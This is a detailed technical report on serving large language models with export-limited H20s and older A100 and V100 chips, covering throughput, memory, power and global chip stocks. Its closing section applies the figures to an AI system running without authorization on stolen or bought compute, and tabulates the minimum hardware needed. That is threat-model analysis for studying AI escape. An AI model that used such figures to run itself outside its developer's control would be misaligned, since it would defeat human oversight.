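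Large operators adjust the ratio as traffic changes. *Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does this across tens of thousands of GPUs, including H20s. ByteDance's software measures the decode chips' output and expands or shrinks both groups together, which raised average GPU utilization by 26.6 percentage points.

### Mixed fleets

An operator with some stronger chips can use them for prefill and leave decode to the H20s. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, compares three ways to run a trillion-parameter model on 96 chips. Prompts average about 27,000 tokens and answers have 1,024. The researchers measured the speed of each phase and used those speeds to calculate each setup's output.

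| Fleet | Prefill nodes | Decode nodes | Requests/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s | 9 H20 | 3 H20 | 2.11 |
| 32 H200s and 64 H20s, simple split | 4 H200 | 8 H20 | 2.45 |
| 32 H200s and 64 H20s, split by prompt length | 4 H200, 3 H20 | 5 H20 | 3.24 |

Giving all the reading to the H200s and all the writing to the H20s raises output by only 16%. The eight H20 nodes could write answers to 6.25 requests per second, but the H200s can't read prompts that fast. Sending only prompts above 19,400 tokens to the H200s and having three H20 nodes read the rest works better, handling 54% more requests than the all-H20 fleet. Since H200s cost more, the gain for the same money is about 15%.

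The simple split also shows that an H200 node reads prompts 2.6 times as fast as an H20 node, in line with the threefold gap for DeepSeek-R1. If a similar gap holds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent with 90% of its text in the cache would need 2 to 5 H100s or H200s to read prompts for each decode H20, instead of 7 to 12 H20s.

Wang and colleagues measured a different pair, using H100s for prefill and H200s for most of the decode. These chips have the same arithmetic speed, so any gain in decode comes from the H200's larger and faster memory. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on agent traffic, 344 H100s and 256 H200s together handled 11.5 requests per second, while 704 H100s alone handled 9.0. Output per unit of cost rose by 32% to 37%. The 141 GB H20 has the same memory as the H200, but its slower arithmetic would reduce the gain at large batch sizes.

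Splitting the phases means sending each request's KV cache from one group of chips to the other. For MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model with a conventional design, a node of H200s reading 32K prompts produces about 60 gigabits of cache per second, too much for an ordinary connection between data centers. Moonshot's model produces about 3 gigabits per second because most of its layers keep a small, fixed-size summary. The H200s in Moonshot's mixed fleet sent 13 gigabits per second in total.

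The two groups can therefore be in different places if the model has a small cache or most of the text is already stored at the decode site. Wang and colleagues connected theirs with two 10-gigabit lines. Large caches still arrived late, and one request in ten waited more than 18 seconds for its first token. When a few H100s at the prefill site began the answers that had large caches, that figure fell to just under 10 seconds. A company could in principle pair its own H20s with stronger chips rented abroad, within the limits of the remote-access rule.

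**Older chips.** An A100 can also handle decode. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HBM Is Not All You Need* that an A100 leaves about 97% of its memory bandwidth idle while reading a 4K-token prompt. They moved prompt reading to four cards from the chip company Tenstorrent, which cost about $1,300 each and have cheaper, slower memory, and used one A100 for decode. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this system served 3.2 times as many requests on time as the best alternative they tried. But with a smaller model and 512-token prompts, two A100s did almost twice as well as the mixed system. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models.

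Sometimes, however, it is better to use the older chip for prefill and the newer one for decode. In an example from the planning tool *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), the cheapest setup used an A100 for prefill and H100s for decode. One A100 could read all the prompts, while each H100 handled 2.5 times as many decode requests as an A100 for 1.8 times the price. Huawei's cloud service also runs prefill on its older 910B chips and decode on the newer 910C, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

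Memory capacity is often the reason. *Cronus* (2025) notes that weaker chips usually have less memory as well as less arithmetic speed. A decode chip that runs out of room for KV caches leaves the stronger prefill chip idle. The H20, with 96 or 141 GB, largely avoids this problem, but a V100 has at most 32 GB.

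## Running large models on A100 and V100 fleets

The H20 is weak at arithmetic. The A100 and V100 also have less memory per chip, and neither can calculate in the number formats in which developers now release many large models. Many owners bought these chips before export controls applied, or in places the controls didn't cover. Before estimating speed, they have to check whether a model fits in memory and whether current software still runs on the chips.

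### How many chips a model needs

The table assumes that a fifth of each chip's memory is kept free for the KV cache and the software's working space, and that the rest holds the weights. The second number in each cell is the first rounded up to a power of two. Operators usually round up this way because most servers hold eight chips and the software splits each layer into equal parts.

| Model and weight format | Weights (GB) | A100 80GB | A100 40GB | V100 32GB |
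|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion, 16-bit | 1,342 | 21 → 32 | 42 → 64 | 53 → 64 |
| 671 billion, 8-bit | 671 | 11 → 16 | 21 → 32 | 27 → 32 |
| 671 billion, 4-bit | 336 | 6 → 8 | 11 → 16 | 14 → 16 |
| 1.6 trillion, 16-bit | 3,200 | 50 → 64 | 100 → 128 | 125 → 128 |
| 1.6 trillion, 8-bit | 1,600 | 25 → 32 | 50 → 64 | 63 → 64 |
| 1.6 trillion, 4-bit | 800 | 13 → 16 | 25 → 32 | 32 → 32 |

SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, publishes recommended setups for DeepSeek-R1: 32 A100s or A800s at 16 bits, 16 at 8 bits and 8 at 4 bits. These match the rounded counts for the 80 GB chip. Twenty-four chips would have enough memory for the 16-bit version, but R1's 128 attention heads can't be divided evenly among them.

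Rounding up the number of chips also provides most of the memory for requests. When eight A100s hold R1 at 4 bits, each stores 42 GB of weights. If the software takes another 14 GB, as Liu's limits imply for the H20, each chip has 24 GB left. In the tensor-parallel layout, where every chip stores the whole cache, that is enough for about 42 requests with 8K of context. Sixteen V100s would each have only 11 GB left after the weights. Even if the software took just 4 GB, only about 12 such requests would fit.

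The 4-bit rows are slightly optimistic for real models, because developers keep some weights at higher precision. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes that 1.6-trillion-parameter model as a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit weights. A model card hosted by FriendliAI describes an A100 version of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. This version keeps the experts in 4 bits and converts everything else to 16-bit, for a total of about 173 GB, or 0.61 bytes per parameter. At the same ratio, V4-Pro would take about 975 GB. That fits on 16 A100s with 80 GB each, at 61 GB per chip. On 32 V100s, it would leave less than 2 GB per chip for anything besides the weights, so a V100 owner would need 64 chips or an uneven split.

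### Getting around missing number formats

Neither chip has FP8 arithmetic, and the V100 also lacks bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that covers the same range of magnitudes as a 32-bit number with fewer digits of precision. The V100's 16-bit format, FP16, has more precision than BF16 but can't represent numbers above 65,504. A model trained in BF16 can produce larger intermediate values, which overflow in FP16. Cognitive Computations, a group that publishes modified models, had to change some of R1's code to prevent overflow when running a 4-bit version in FP16.

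The usual workaround is to store the weights in 4 or 8 bits and expand them to 16 before multiplying. A kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, expands them inside the processor and applies a stored scaling factor. The arithmetic still runs at 16-bit speed, and the expansion adds work.

An A100 running a dense model with 16-bit weights is limited by memory bandwidth until it reaches a batch of about 153 requests, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With 4-bit weights, it reads a quarter as many bytes per step, so arithmetic becomes the limit at about 38 requests. Consistent with this, Cognitive Computations found that the 4-bit version of R1 was faster than the 8-bit version for small batches and slower for large ones.

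Newer chips also use the technique. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a deployment recipe for the H200, runs the experts through Marlin, a family of kernels that use this technique, because the H200 has no 4-bit arithmetic either. Marlin works on the A100. According to vLLM's *Supported Hardware for Quantization Kernels*, an older compatibility chart, the V100 does not support Marlin but does support kernels for GPTQ, another 4-bit format.

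The A100 can also run models using 8-bit integers (INT8), which it processes at twice its 16-bit speed. *INT8 Quantization and Inference Optimization of DeepSeek R1 Model*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes the conversion. Meituan's engineers expanded R1's FP8 weights to BF16, then rounded them to integers, with a scaling factor to map the integers back to the original range. One version has a separate factor for every block of 128 by 128 weights, which limits rounding errors but requires rescaling several times during each multiplication. The other has one factor per channel, which is faster but more sensitive to unusually large weights.

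| R1 on 32 A100s | Grade-school math (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Output (tokens/s) | Output per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, one copy on 32 chips | 95.5% | 87.1% | 3,342 | 104 |
| INT8 by block, two copies on 16 chips | 95.8% | 87.1% | 4,450 | 139 |
| INT8 by channel, two copies on 16 chips | 95.6% | 87.2% | 5,036 | 157 |

The block-wise results come from a model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the channel-wise results come from Meituan's *DeepSeek-R1-Channel-INT8*. The differences in accuracy are too small to matter, though both tests are fairly easy for a model of this strength. The 50% gain in speed probably comes from INT8, which speeds up both memory reads and arithmetic, and from running each copy on 16 chips instead of 32, which reduces the data sent between servers.

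A100 owners need patched software to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The converted model runs on a modified version of SGLang, with speculative decoding and a context of up to a million tokens. Volunteers or users, rather than the official release, provided A100 support for this 2026 model within months.

### The V100's shrinking software support

NVIDIA gives each chip design a version number called compute capability. The V100 is 7.0 and the A100 is 8.0. Much of the software for large models now requires 7.5 or higher, which excludes the V100.

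NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that developers cannot build programs for the V100 with version 13 of CUDA, the company's programming tools, and have to stay on version 12.9. Existing programs still run, with a driver that NVIDIA will support until mid-2028.

PyTorch, the framework most serving software depends on, has dropped V100 support from its CUDA 12.8 builds for release 2.11. Its developers wanted to use a newer version of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, which no longer supports the chip. The CUDA 12.6 builds still support the V100, according to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*.

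That has not been enough to keep the main serving programs working on the V100. vLLM's installation guide, *GPU*, still listed the chip in its edition for version 0.18.1, but the current edition requires compute capability 7.5, and the V100 has 7.0. In the forum thread *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a user reports that installation failed on V100s even with CUDA 12.6. The reply, apparently from the forum's bot, names 0.18 as the last series that works on them.

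SGLang stops with an error on GPUs below compute capability 7.5, such as the V100, according to the technical notes in wener.me's *sglang*. The notes give the same minimum for FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels. An owner can keep running an old version of vLLM, but new models usually need new code, so the V100 falls further behind with each release.

1CatAI's *1Cat-vLLM*, an enthusiast project, adapts vLLM to the V100 with its own attention and 4-bit kernels. The largest model in its recommended setups is a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, which runs on four V100s with a 256K-token context and one request at a time. Support for FP8 models is experimental, and the recommended setups include no model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The project shows that V100s can run modern mixture-of-experts models, but someone would still have to write and test the code for a much larger one.

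### Measured speeds on the A100

The most detailed A100 measurements for R1 come from a model card on Hugging Face for a 4-bit version. They cover eight-chip servers:

| Test | Eight A100s (tokens/s) | Eight H100s or H200s (tokens/s) | A100 speed as share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, one request, very short prompt | 46.8 | 61.5 | 76% |
| Writing, one request, 63K prompt | 30.4 | 54.3 | 56% |
| Writing, 32 requests, 4K prompts, per user | 12.8 | 30.1 | 43% |
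| Reading prompts | 2,442 | 4,732 | 52% |

One person using a whole A100 server gets 47 tokens per second, well above reading speed. When 32 users share the server, each gets about 13 tokens per second, slightly below the slowest tier Ant Group offers on H20s.

For a single request with a short prompt, eight A100s need only about 1.2 ms to read the weights for each token, but the measured step takes 21 ms. Most of that time comes from delays that are similar on the A100 and H100, so the A100 is nearly as fast.

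The long prompt adds about 11.5 ms to each step on the A100s and 2 ms on the newer chips. Reading the larger cache should take the A100 only about 2.2 ms, so the attention kernel evidently used the A100's bandwidth poorly. The kernel was a community port of code that DeepSeek wrote for newer chips.

The speed of reading prompts (prefill) is even further below what the hardware allows. At 2,442 tokens per second, the A100s were using about 7% of their peak 16-bit arithmetic speed. At half their peak, they would read about 17,000 tokens per second, roughly what Zhang and colleagues measured on a node of H20s. The A100 has twice the H20's 16-bit speed, so with well-tuned software it might be faster than the H20 at prefill.

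Software has already made the same chips considerably faster. In February 2025, Cognitive Computations' *DeepSeek R1 AWQ* reported 27 tokens per second for one request on eight A100s. A later version of the model card reported 38, and the table's figure of 46.8 is 73% above the first.

Meituan's 157 tokens per second per chip is a better estimate of throughput in a busy service than the 51 per chip from the 32-request test. Ant Group's H20s generated about 357 per chip, averaged over prefill and decode. The comparison is loose because the prompt lengths may differ and Meituan's launch commands did not turn on speculative decoding. Still, a roughly twofold gap between an A100 and an H20 is plausible because the H20 has twice the memory bandwidth.

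AMD's MI250, a 2021 accelerator, is a useful stand-in for the A100 because it also lacks 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running the 284-billion-parameter model on four MI250s, which each have two processors with 64 GB of memory each. The system generated 89 tokens per second for one request, a total of 1,042 for 32 simultaneous requests (33 per user), and a total of 1,327 for 64 (21 per user). It read prompts of 16K to 32K tokens at about 10,000 tokens per second.

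Eight 80 GB A100s have about a quarter more memory bandwidth than those four MI250s and 70% more 16-bit arithmetic throughput, according to the manufacturers' specifications, so they should do at least as well with equally well-tuned software. Old hardware can also stay useful much longer when models are designed to need less compute for inference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, uses only 13 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as R1.

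There is no measurement to cite for the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on A100s, but its minimum time per pass can be calculated. Split across sixteen chips, the weights would take up about 61 GB on each. A large batch uses nearly all the experts, so each chip would need at least 30 ms per pass just to read its weights. Without speculative decoding, no user could get more than 33 tokens per second, and the measurements above suggest that the real figure would be far lower. The 141 GB H20 could read the same 61 GB in 13 ms.

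### Why links matter more on older chips

Spreading a model over more chips shortens the time each chip spends reading weights, but not the delays between chips. For R1, those delays come to 4.0 ms per token at the rate Liu measured on H20s. Eight A100s holding the 4-bit version would add 1.2 ms of reading, for a total of 5.2 ms. Using thirty-two A100s instead would cut the reading to 0.3 ms and the total to 4.3 ms, reducing the time per token by 17% with four times the hardware.

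The volume of data also adds delay, and it grows with the batch size and prompt length. Each chip sends and receives about as much data in a group of 32 as in a group of eight, but the larger group has to send some of it over the network between servers. In NVIDIA's DGX A100 server, each chip can send about 300 GB/s to other chips in the server but only about 25 GB/s to other servers. For each chip in the DGX-1, which has eight V100s, the figures are about 150 GB/s and 6 GB/s.

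The V100's small memory and slow links make each other worse, because a large model needs more V100s and therefore more servers, which puts more traffic on the slowest connection, the network between servers. NVIDIA's DGX-2 is an exception because it has 16 V100s in one server with full-speed links between them. Its 512 GB of memory could hold R1 at 4 bits without using an outside network.

In an extreme case, exchanging data between cards can take up most of the prefill time. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next FP6-INT8* documents a model running on two CMP 170HX cards, which NVIDIA made for cryptocurrency mining from the same processor design as the A100. The cards exchange data at only about 1.2 GB/s, which takes about 2 of the 3.2 seconds they need to read each 4,096 tokens. The developer estimates that A100s with an ordinary 25 GB/s connection would spend 0.1 seconds on the exchange and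 finish in 1.3 seconds.

### A calculated limit for the V100

Published V100 measurements cover much smaller models. The Indian cloud company E2E Networks, for instance, tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on four V100s. For R1, the counting method used for the H20 gives a lower bound on the time per token, assuming 16 V100s, 4-bit weights, 8K of context, the tensor-parallel layout and Liu's network figures.

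| Time per step (ms) | One request | 12 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| Reading KV cache | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Network | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| No overlap, total | 6.1 | 21.6 |

The 16 chips can handle about 12 requests at once. At that load, each user would get at most 46 tokens per second, or 65 if the chips' operations overlapped perfectly, for a total of 550 to 780 tokens per second.

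These figures are upper limits on speed, and they assume kernels that no one appears to have published. In the 4-bit tests above, eight A100s reached roughly a quarter to a third of the equivalent limit. If V100s did the same, 12 users would each get about 12 to 20 tokens per second, which is slow but usable for reading and adequate for a program running unattended overnight. The small number of simultaneous requests is a more serious weakness, because it would limit the total output of 16 chips to perhaps 200 tokens per second.

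### Argonne's A100 service

Argonne National Laboratory has run an inference service for scientists on A100s since July 2024. Its cluster, Sophia, has 24 DGX A100 servers, 22 of them with 40 GB chips. *FIRST* (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that lets researchers send requests to the cluster much as they would to a commercial provider.

The main test ran Llama 3.3, a dense model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on one server. With all 1,000 test requests submitted at once, the server generated 1,677 tokens per second, and the median request took 47 seconds from start to finish. At one request per second, the median was 9 seconds. A batch mode for jobs that can wait reached 2,117 tokens per second.

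Four servers generated 4,131 tokens per second, only 2.9 times as many as one server in the same test. The bottleneck was the software that distributes requests, not the A100s or their links.

In its first 10 months, the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users and generated over 10 billion tokens. That averages about 380 tokens per second, less than a quarter of what one of the 24 servers can generate. The cluster also runs other work, and the service unloads any model that has been idle for two hours to free its chips. The next user of that model then waits for a free server and for the weights to load, which takes longest for the biggest models. Because demand is modest and uneven, old chips are good enough for this kind of owner.

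Sophia could in principle hold much larger models than the 70-billion-parameter model tested. By the counts above, R1 at 4 bits needs two of its 40 GB servers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, converted in the same way as V4-Flash, would fit across Sophia's two 80 GB servers or four of its 40 GB servers.

### Power, wear and replacement

Measurements of A100 energy use on frontier-sized models are scarce, but the specifications give a first estimate. The table shows each chip's speed divided by its maximum rated power.

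| Chip | Rated power (W) | Memory bandwidth per watt (GB/s) | Arithmetic per watt (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 32GB | 300 | 3.0 | 0.4 (16-bit) |
| A100 80GB | 400 | 5.1 | 1.6 (8-bit) |
| H20 96GB | 400 | 10.0 | 0.7 (8-bit) |
| H100 | 700 | 4.8 | 2.8 (8-bit) |
| H200 | 700 | 6.9 | 2.8 (8-bit) |
| B200 | 1,000 | 8.0 | 4.5 (8-bit) |

The A100 should use about as much energy per token as an H100 when memory bandwidth limits speed, and about 1.8 times as much when arithmetic does. The V100 is less efficient in both cases. In E2E Networks' tests, it generated 3.41 tokens per second per watt, compared with 4.12 for the A30, a smaller chip from the A100's generation.

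Memory capacity also affects energy use, because a chip with more memory can serve more requests at once and so spread the energy of reading the model's weights over more tokens. *The 1/W Law* (2026) estimates that an H200 running a 70-billion-parameter model produces 2.1 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100, although both have the same arithmetic speed and power rating. It estimates 2.8 times for the B200. Of the power figures used, only the H100's was measured. The same effect of memory capacity should make the 40 GB A100 noticeably less efficient than the 80 GB version.

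*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for the newer chip in most cases. When both chips generated text at the same speed, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The largest saving was 82%, for a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. For a related model, however, eight H100s used 33% less energy than two B200s, because the H100s could handle 192 requests at once and the B200s only 64. A larger number of older chips can therefore use less energy than a few newer ones if the speed requirement keeps batches small on the newer chips.

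The gap between whole systems is much wider. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 tokens per second per chip for decoding with R1 or the related V3. At the GB200's rated 1,200 watts, that is 0.09 joules per token. Meituan's best A100 result is 2.5 joules per token at rated power, 28 times as much. The chips' specifications explain at most about a fivefold difference. The rest comes from software, batch size, faster links and the fact that Meituan's chips also processed prompts.

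An owner who has already paid for A100s may still have little reason to replace them. NVIDIA rates a DGX A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts, or about 0.8 kilowatts per chip. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each A100 costs about 8 cents an hour. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives a cost per token that implies an H100 costs about $1.17 an hour. In the 4-bit tests, an H100 did the work of at most 2.4 A100s, which use about 20 cents of electricity an hour. Staff, cooling and repairs for those A100s would have to add about 97 cents an hour before renting an H100 became cheaper.

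The calculation changes when space or grid power is scarce, because an operator who can't get more electricity gives up a lot of output by running A100s with it. It also changes for operators who have to rent the old chips. E2E Networks charges 400 rupees an hour for four V100s, or roughly a dollar per chip, which is close to the H100 price.

A laboratory may also keep an old cluster because of its data. Tanikanti and colleagues point out that some scientific data is not allowed to leave the laboratory, and that some datasets are too large to send to a cloud provider.

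Reliable public data on failure rates for A100s and V100s this late in their lives is hard to find. The effect of failures depends on how many chips each copy of a model needs. If one chip in 20 failed each year, a copy on eight A100s would stop about once every two and a half years, and a copy on 64 V100s about every four months. The other copies would keep running, whereas a training job across the whole cluster would have to restart from its last saved state. Operators can also take spare parts from retired servers, so a large fleet can shrink gradually over several years.

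The end of software support may force V100s out of use before hardware limits do. NVIDIA will stop fixing security flaws in the V100's driver after mid-2028, which matters more to a company serving outside customers than to someone running a private machine offline.

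## Adding up what a fleet can run

The measured speeds let us estimate how many copies of a model a fleet can run. A **copy** here means one stream of generated tokens, such as one conversation or one agent working on a task, rather than one set of weights loaded into memory. Sixteen H20s holding a single set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights can generate 256 streams at once, because batching lets all the requests share those weights.

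An agent writes nothing while it waits for a web page to load or a test to finish, so a fleet can keep more agents in progress than it has streams, as long as it can store all the agents' caches.

### Streams by context length

The table uses the largest batches that LMSYS measured on 141 GB H20s at no less than about 30 tokens per second per stream.

| Context (tokens) | Chips in group | Streams in group | Tokens/s per stream | Streams per 1,000 decode chips |
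|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 16 | 256 | 36 | 16,000 |
| 128K | 16 | 256 | 32 | 16,000 |
| 256K | 32 | 512 | 29 | 16,000 |
| 512K | 32 | 256 | 38 | 8,000 |
| 1M | 32 | 128 | 44 | 4,000 |

Up to 256K, a longer context slows each stream slightly but doesn't reduce the number of streams. Beyond that, memory runs out, and each doubling of the context halves the number of streams. The remaining streams are faster because fewer of them share each chip.

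### Subtracting prefill, failures and idle time

These counts cover only chips that are busy writing. A real fleet also has chips that read prompts, wait for work or need repair.

**Failures.** Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, cites two studies of GPU failures. They imply that each chip fails once every 2.9 years on an older cluster and about once every 9 years on H100s. At those rates, a group of 16 chips would stop once every two to seven months. If each repair took a week, the group would be down for 3–10% of the time, but an operator with spare servers could cut that to well under 1%. Epoch also assumes that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, which would mean that about 3% of all H20s had failed permanently by the end of 2026. A total deduction of 5% for failures seems reasonable.

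The deduction for **idle time** is more of a guess. TrendForce reports that Blackwell, Hopper and Ampere GPUs were running at full utilization in late 2025, but a rented chip may still sit idle at night. The estimates below assume that working chips are busy 70% of the time. That leaves an average of 665 busy chips for every 1,000 H20s delivered.

Prefill takes the largest share, and that share depends on how many tokens a model reads for each token it writes. With an 8K prompt and an 8K answer, a fleet needs about one prefill chip for each decode chip. Reading a fresh million-token context takes 16 chips 79 seconds, or about 1,270 chip-seconds. A decode chip could write 225,000 tokens in that time.

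| Use of 1,000 delivered H20s | Prefill chips per decode chip | Streams | Tokens/s per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deductions, 8K context | 0 | 16,000 | 36 |
| 8K prompt, 8K answer | 1 | 5,200 | 36 |
| 64K agent, 98.7% of text in cache | 1–2 | 3,500–5,300 | 32 |
| 64K agent, 90% of text in cache | 7–12 | 820–1,330 | 32 |
| 1M context, 225,000 tokens written per full read | 1 | 1,330 | 44 |
| 1M context, 22,500 tokens written per full read | 10 | 240 | 44 |

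A fleet can run fewer streams when each one must be faster. With 8K-token prompts and 8K-token answers, the same 1,000 chips could run about 9,100 streams at 24 tokens per second, 3,100 at 50, or 590 at 77. At higher speeds, each decode chip generates fewer tokens in total and so needs less prefill capacity to support it, which partly offsets the drop in streams.

These figures assume Ant Group's tuned software and a model the size of V4-Pro. A less skilled operator or a larger model would mean fewer streams.

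### How many H20s NVIDIA delivered

In April 2025, IFP warned that more than 1.3 million H20s were about to go to China. The figure came from dividing the value of orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, reported in the press as at least $16 billion, by about $12,000 per chip. It counted only chips on order, in addition to the roughly one million H20s already in the country.

Shortly after IFP published its warning, NVIDIA disclosed the license requirement that stopped H20 shipments. The company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*. That sum covered inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, so dividing it by the chip's price would not give the number of undelivered H20s.

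The best delivery figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that aims to count chips delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running yet. The H20 estimates start from NVIDIA's revenue. In the quarter from February to April 2025, for example, the company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s. At the average price of about $11,400 that Epoch AI uses for that year, this is about 400,000 chips. The database then spreads each quarter's sales over calendar quarters:

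| Period | H20s delivered | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 963,000 | 743,000–1,251,000 |
| January–March 2025 | 362,000 | 298,000–440,000 |
| April–June 2025 | 153,000 | 129,000–181,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 17,000 | 14,000–20,000 |
| Total | 1,495,000 | 1,185,000–1,892,000 |

The ranges for 2024 and for the total are sums of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for single quarters. They are probably somewhat too wide, since errors in different quarters would partly cancel out. The 2024 figure agrees with an analysts' estimate of about one million.

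About 530,000 H20s were delivered in 2025, so at most that many of the 1.33 million chips in the $16 billion order arrived that year. Adding the full pending order to the million chips already in China would give 2.3 million, about 50% too many.

The government reversed course that summer and granted licenses to a few Chinese customers, but sales did not recover. NVIDIA recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, Fortune (2025) reported. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts all 1,495,000 H20s as Chinese purchases, which is slightly too high because NVIDIA sold some outside China.

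Chinese officials were pushing data centers toward domestic chips, and companies were told to stop ordering NVIDIA's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of H20s, or roughly 4,400 chips. TrendForce reports that the large orders NVIDIA had hoped for never came.

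Tom's Hardware also reports a market count that seems to contradict these figures. It lists 160,000 units for AMD, a 4% share, which implies a total of about 4 million. Subtracting AMD's units and 1.65 million Chinese ones leaves about 2.2 million for NVIDIA, more than all the H20s in Epoch's database. The count probably includes smaller cards. Its AMD figure is also about five times the 32,500 MI308s that ChinaTalk lists.

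IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that H200 shipments began in the quarter that ended in July and made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's $89 billion in data-center revenue. At about $25,600 per chip, the 2025 average that Epoch uses for the H100 and H200, that is fewer than 35,000 chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that NVIDIA's latest forecast, from November, still assumes no revenue from data-center computing chips in China. The H20 stock has therefore probably changed little since 2025.

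### A100s and V100s

Counts of older chips are much less certain. Epoch's sales data begin in 2022 and show about 900,000 A100s (690,000 to 1.16 million) and 120,000 A800s sold in 2022 and 2023.

A second estimate from Epoch, covering earlier years, combines a list of known AI clusters with NVIDIA's revenue to work out how much computing power each generation of chips provides. By the end of 2021, the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, provided 220 million trillion operations per second. Dividing by the A100's 16-bit speed gives about 700,000 chips. Adding the later sales brings the total to 1.7 million.

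The second method alone gives a higher peak for the Ampere generation, equivalent to 2.9 million A100s in 2024. That implies about twice as many chips added after 2021 as the sales data show. The lower total is more credible because Epoch's sales model comes close to figures NVIDIA has disclosed for later chips, while the known clusters account for only about a fifth of NVIDIA's data-center sales.

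Only the second method is available for the V100. Its generation, Volta, peaked at the equivalent of about 880,000 V100s in 2021 and still provided the equivalent of 650,000 at the end of 2024.

Many of these chips have since failed or gone out of service. If Epoch's assumption about chip lifespans holds, a little over half of the A100s and A800s would still work at the end of 2026, but only about 100,000 V100s would. Those figures may be too low, because some of the failures in the studies behind that assumption didn't destroy the chip.

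### What the whole stock could run

Multiplying the number of chips likely to be working by the number of streams each can generate gives an upper limit for each group. The limit doesn't account for prefill or idle time.

| Chip | Sold (millions) | Working at end of 2026 (millions) | Model | Streams per chip | Tokens/s per stream | Most streams (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1.2–1.9 | 1.2–1.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16 | 36 | 19–29 |
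| A100 and A800 | 1.7–2.9 | 1.0–1.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 4 | 13 | 4–7 |
| V100 | 0.9 | 0.1–0.65 | DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 0.75 | 12–20 | 0.1–0.5 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because R1 is less than half the size of V4-Pro and the V100 speed is an estimate. The A100 row also assumes 80 GB chips, although many A100s have 40 GB. Still, the H20s would generate roughly ten times as many tokens as the A100s, while running a larger model. Part of that gap comes from software, because Meituan got three times as much output from each A100 as the test behind this table did.

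The deductions sharply reduce the H20 total. About 1.5 million delivered chips could run 5 to 8 million streams for agents whose text is nearly all cached, but only 1.2 to 2 million if a tenth of the text is new at each step. With million-token contexts and frequent rereading, the total falls to around 360,000 streams.

The sales figures don't separate H20s with 96 GB of memory from those with 141 GB, so the number of each is also uncertain. The 96 GB version has less room for long contexts, but it works well for prefill, and a fleet that serves agents may need most of its chips for prefill.

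Unlike most H20s, most A100s are outside China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 198,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, together less than a fifth of even the lower worldwide total.

Analysts often convert different chips to "H100 equivalents" by peak arithmetic speed before adding them up. By that measure, the H20 stock equals about 224,000 H100s. But in the R1 comparison, an H800 produced only 2.7 times as much output as an H20, so for that kind of decoding the stock equals about 550,000. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, it would equal 1.8 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges this weakness in the measure and uses it for lack of a better one.

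### An AI system running without authorization

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system acting outside human control. Researchers studying this danger generally consider a system that has a copy of its own weights, runs on hardware its developer does not control, and buys or steals computing time. For such a system, the smallest set of chips that can run the model matters more than the world's total.

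| Hardware | Model | Streams | Tokens/s per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H20s (141 GB) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 183–271 |
| 16 H20s (141 GB), lower delay | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 | up to 51 |
| 16 H20s (141 GB), higher output | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 256 | 36 |
| 8 A100s (80 GB) | DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 1 or 32 | 47 or 13 |
| 16 V100s (32 GB) | DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 12 | 12–20 (estimated) |

One server can therefore run a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, and it generates a single stream of output faster than a busy commercial fleet of the same chips would.

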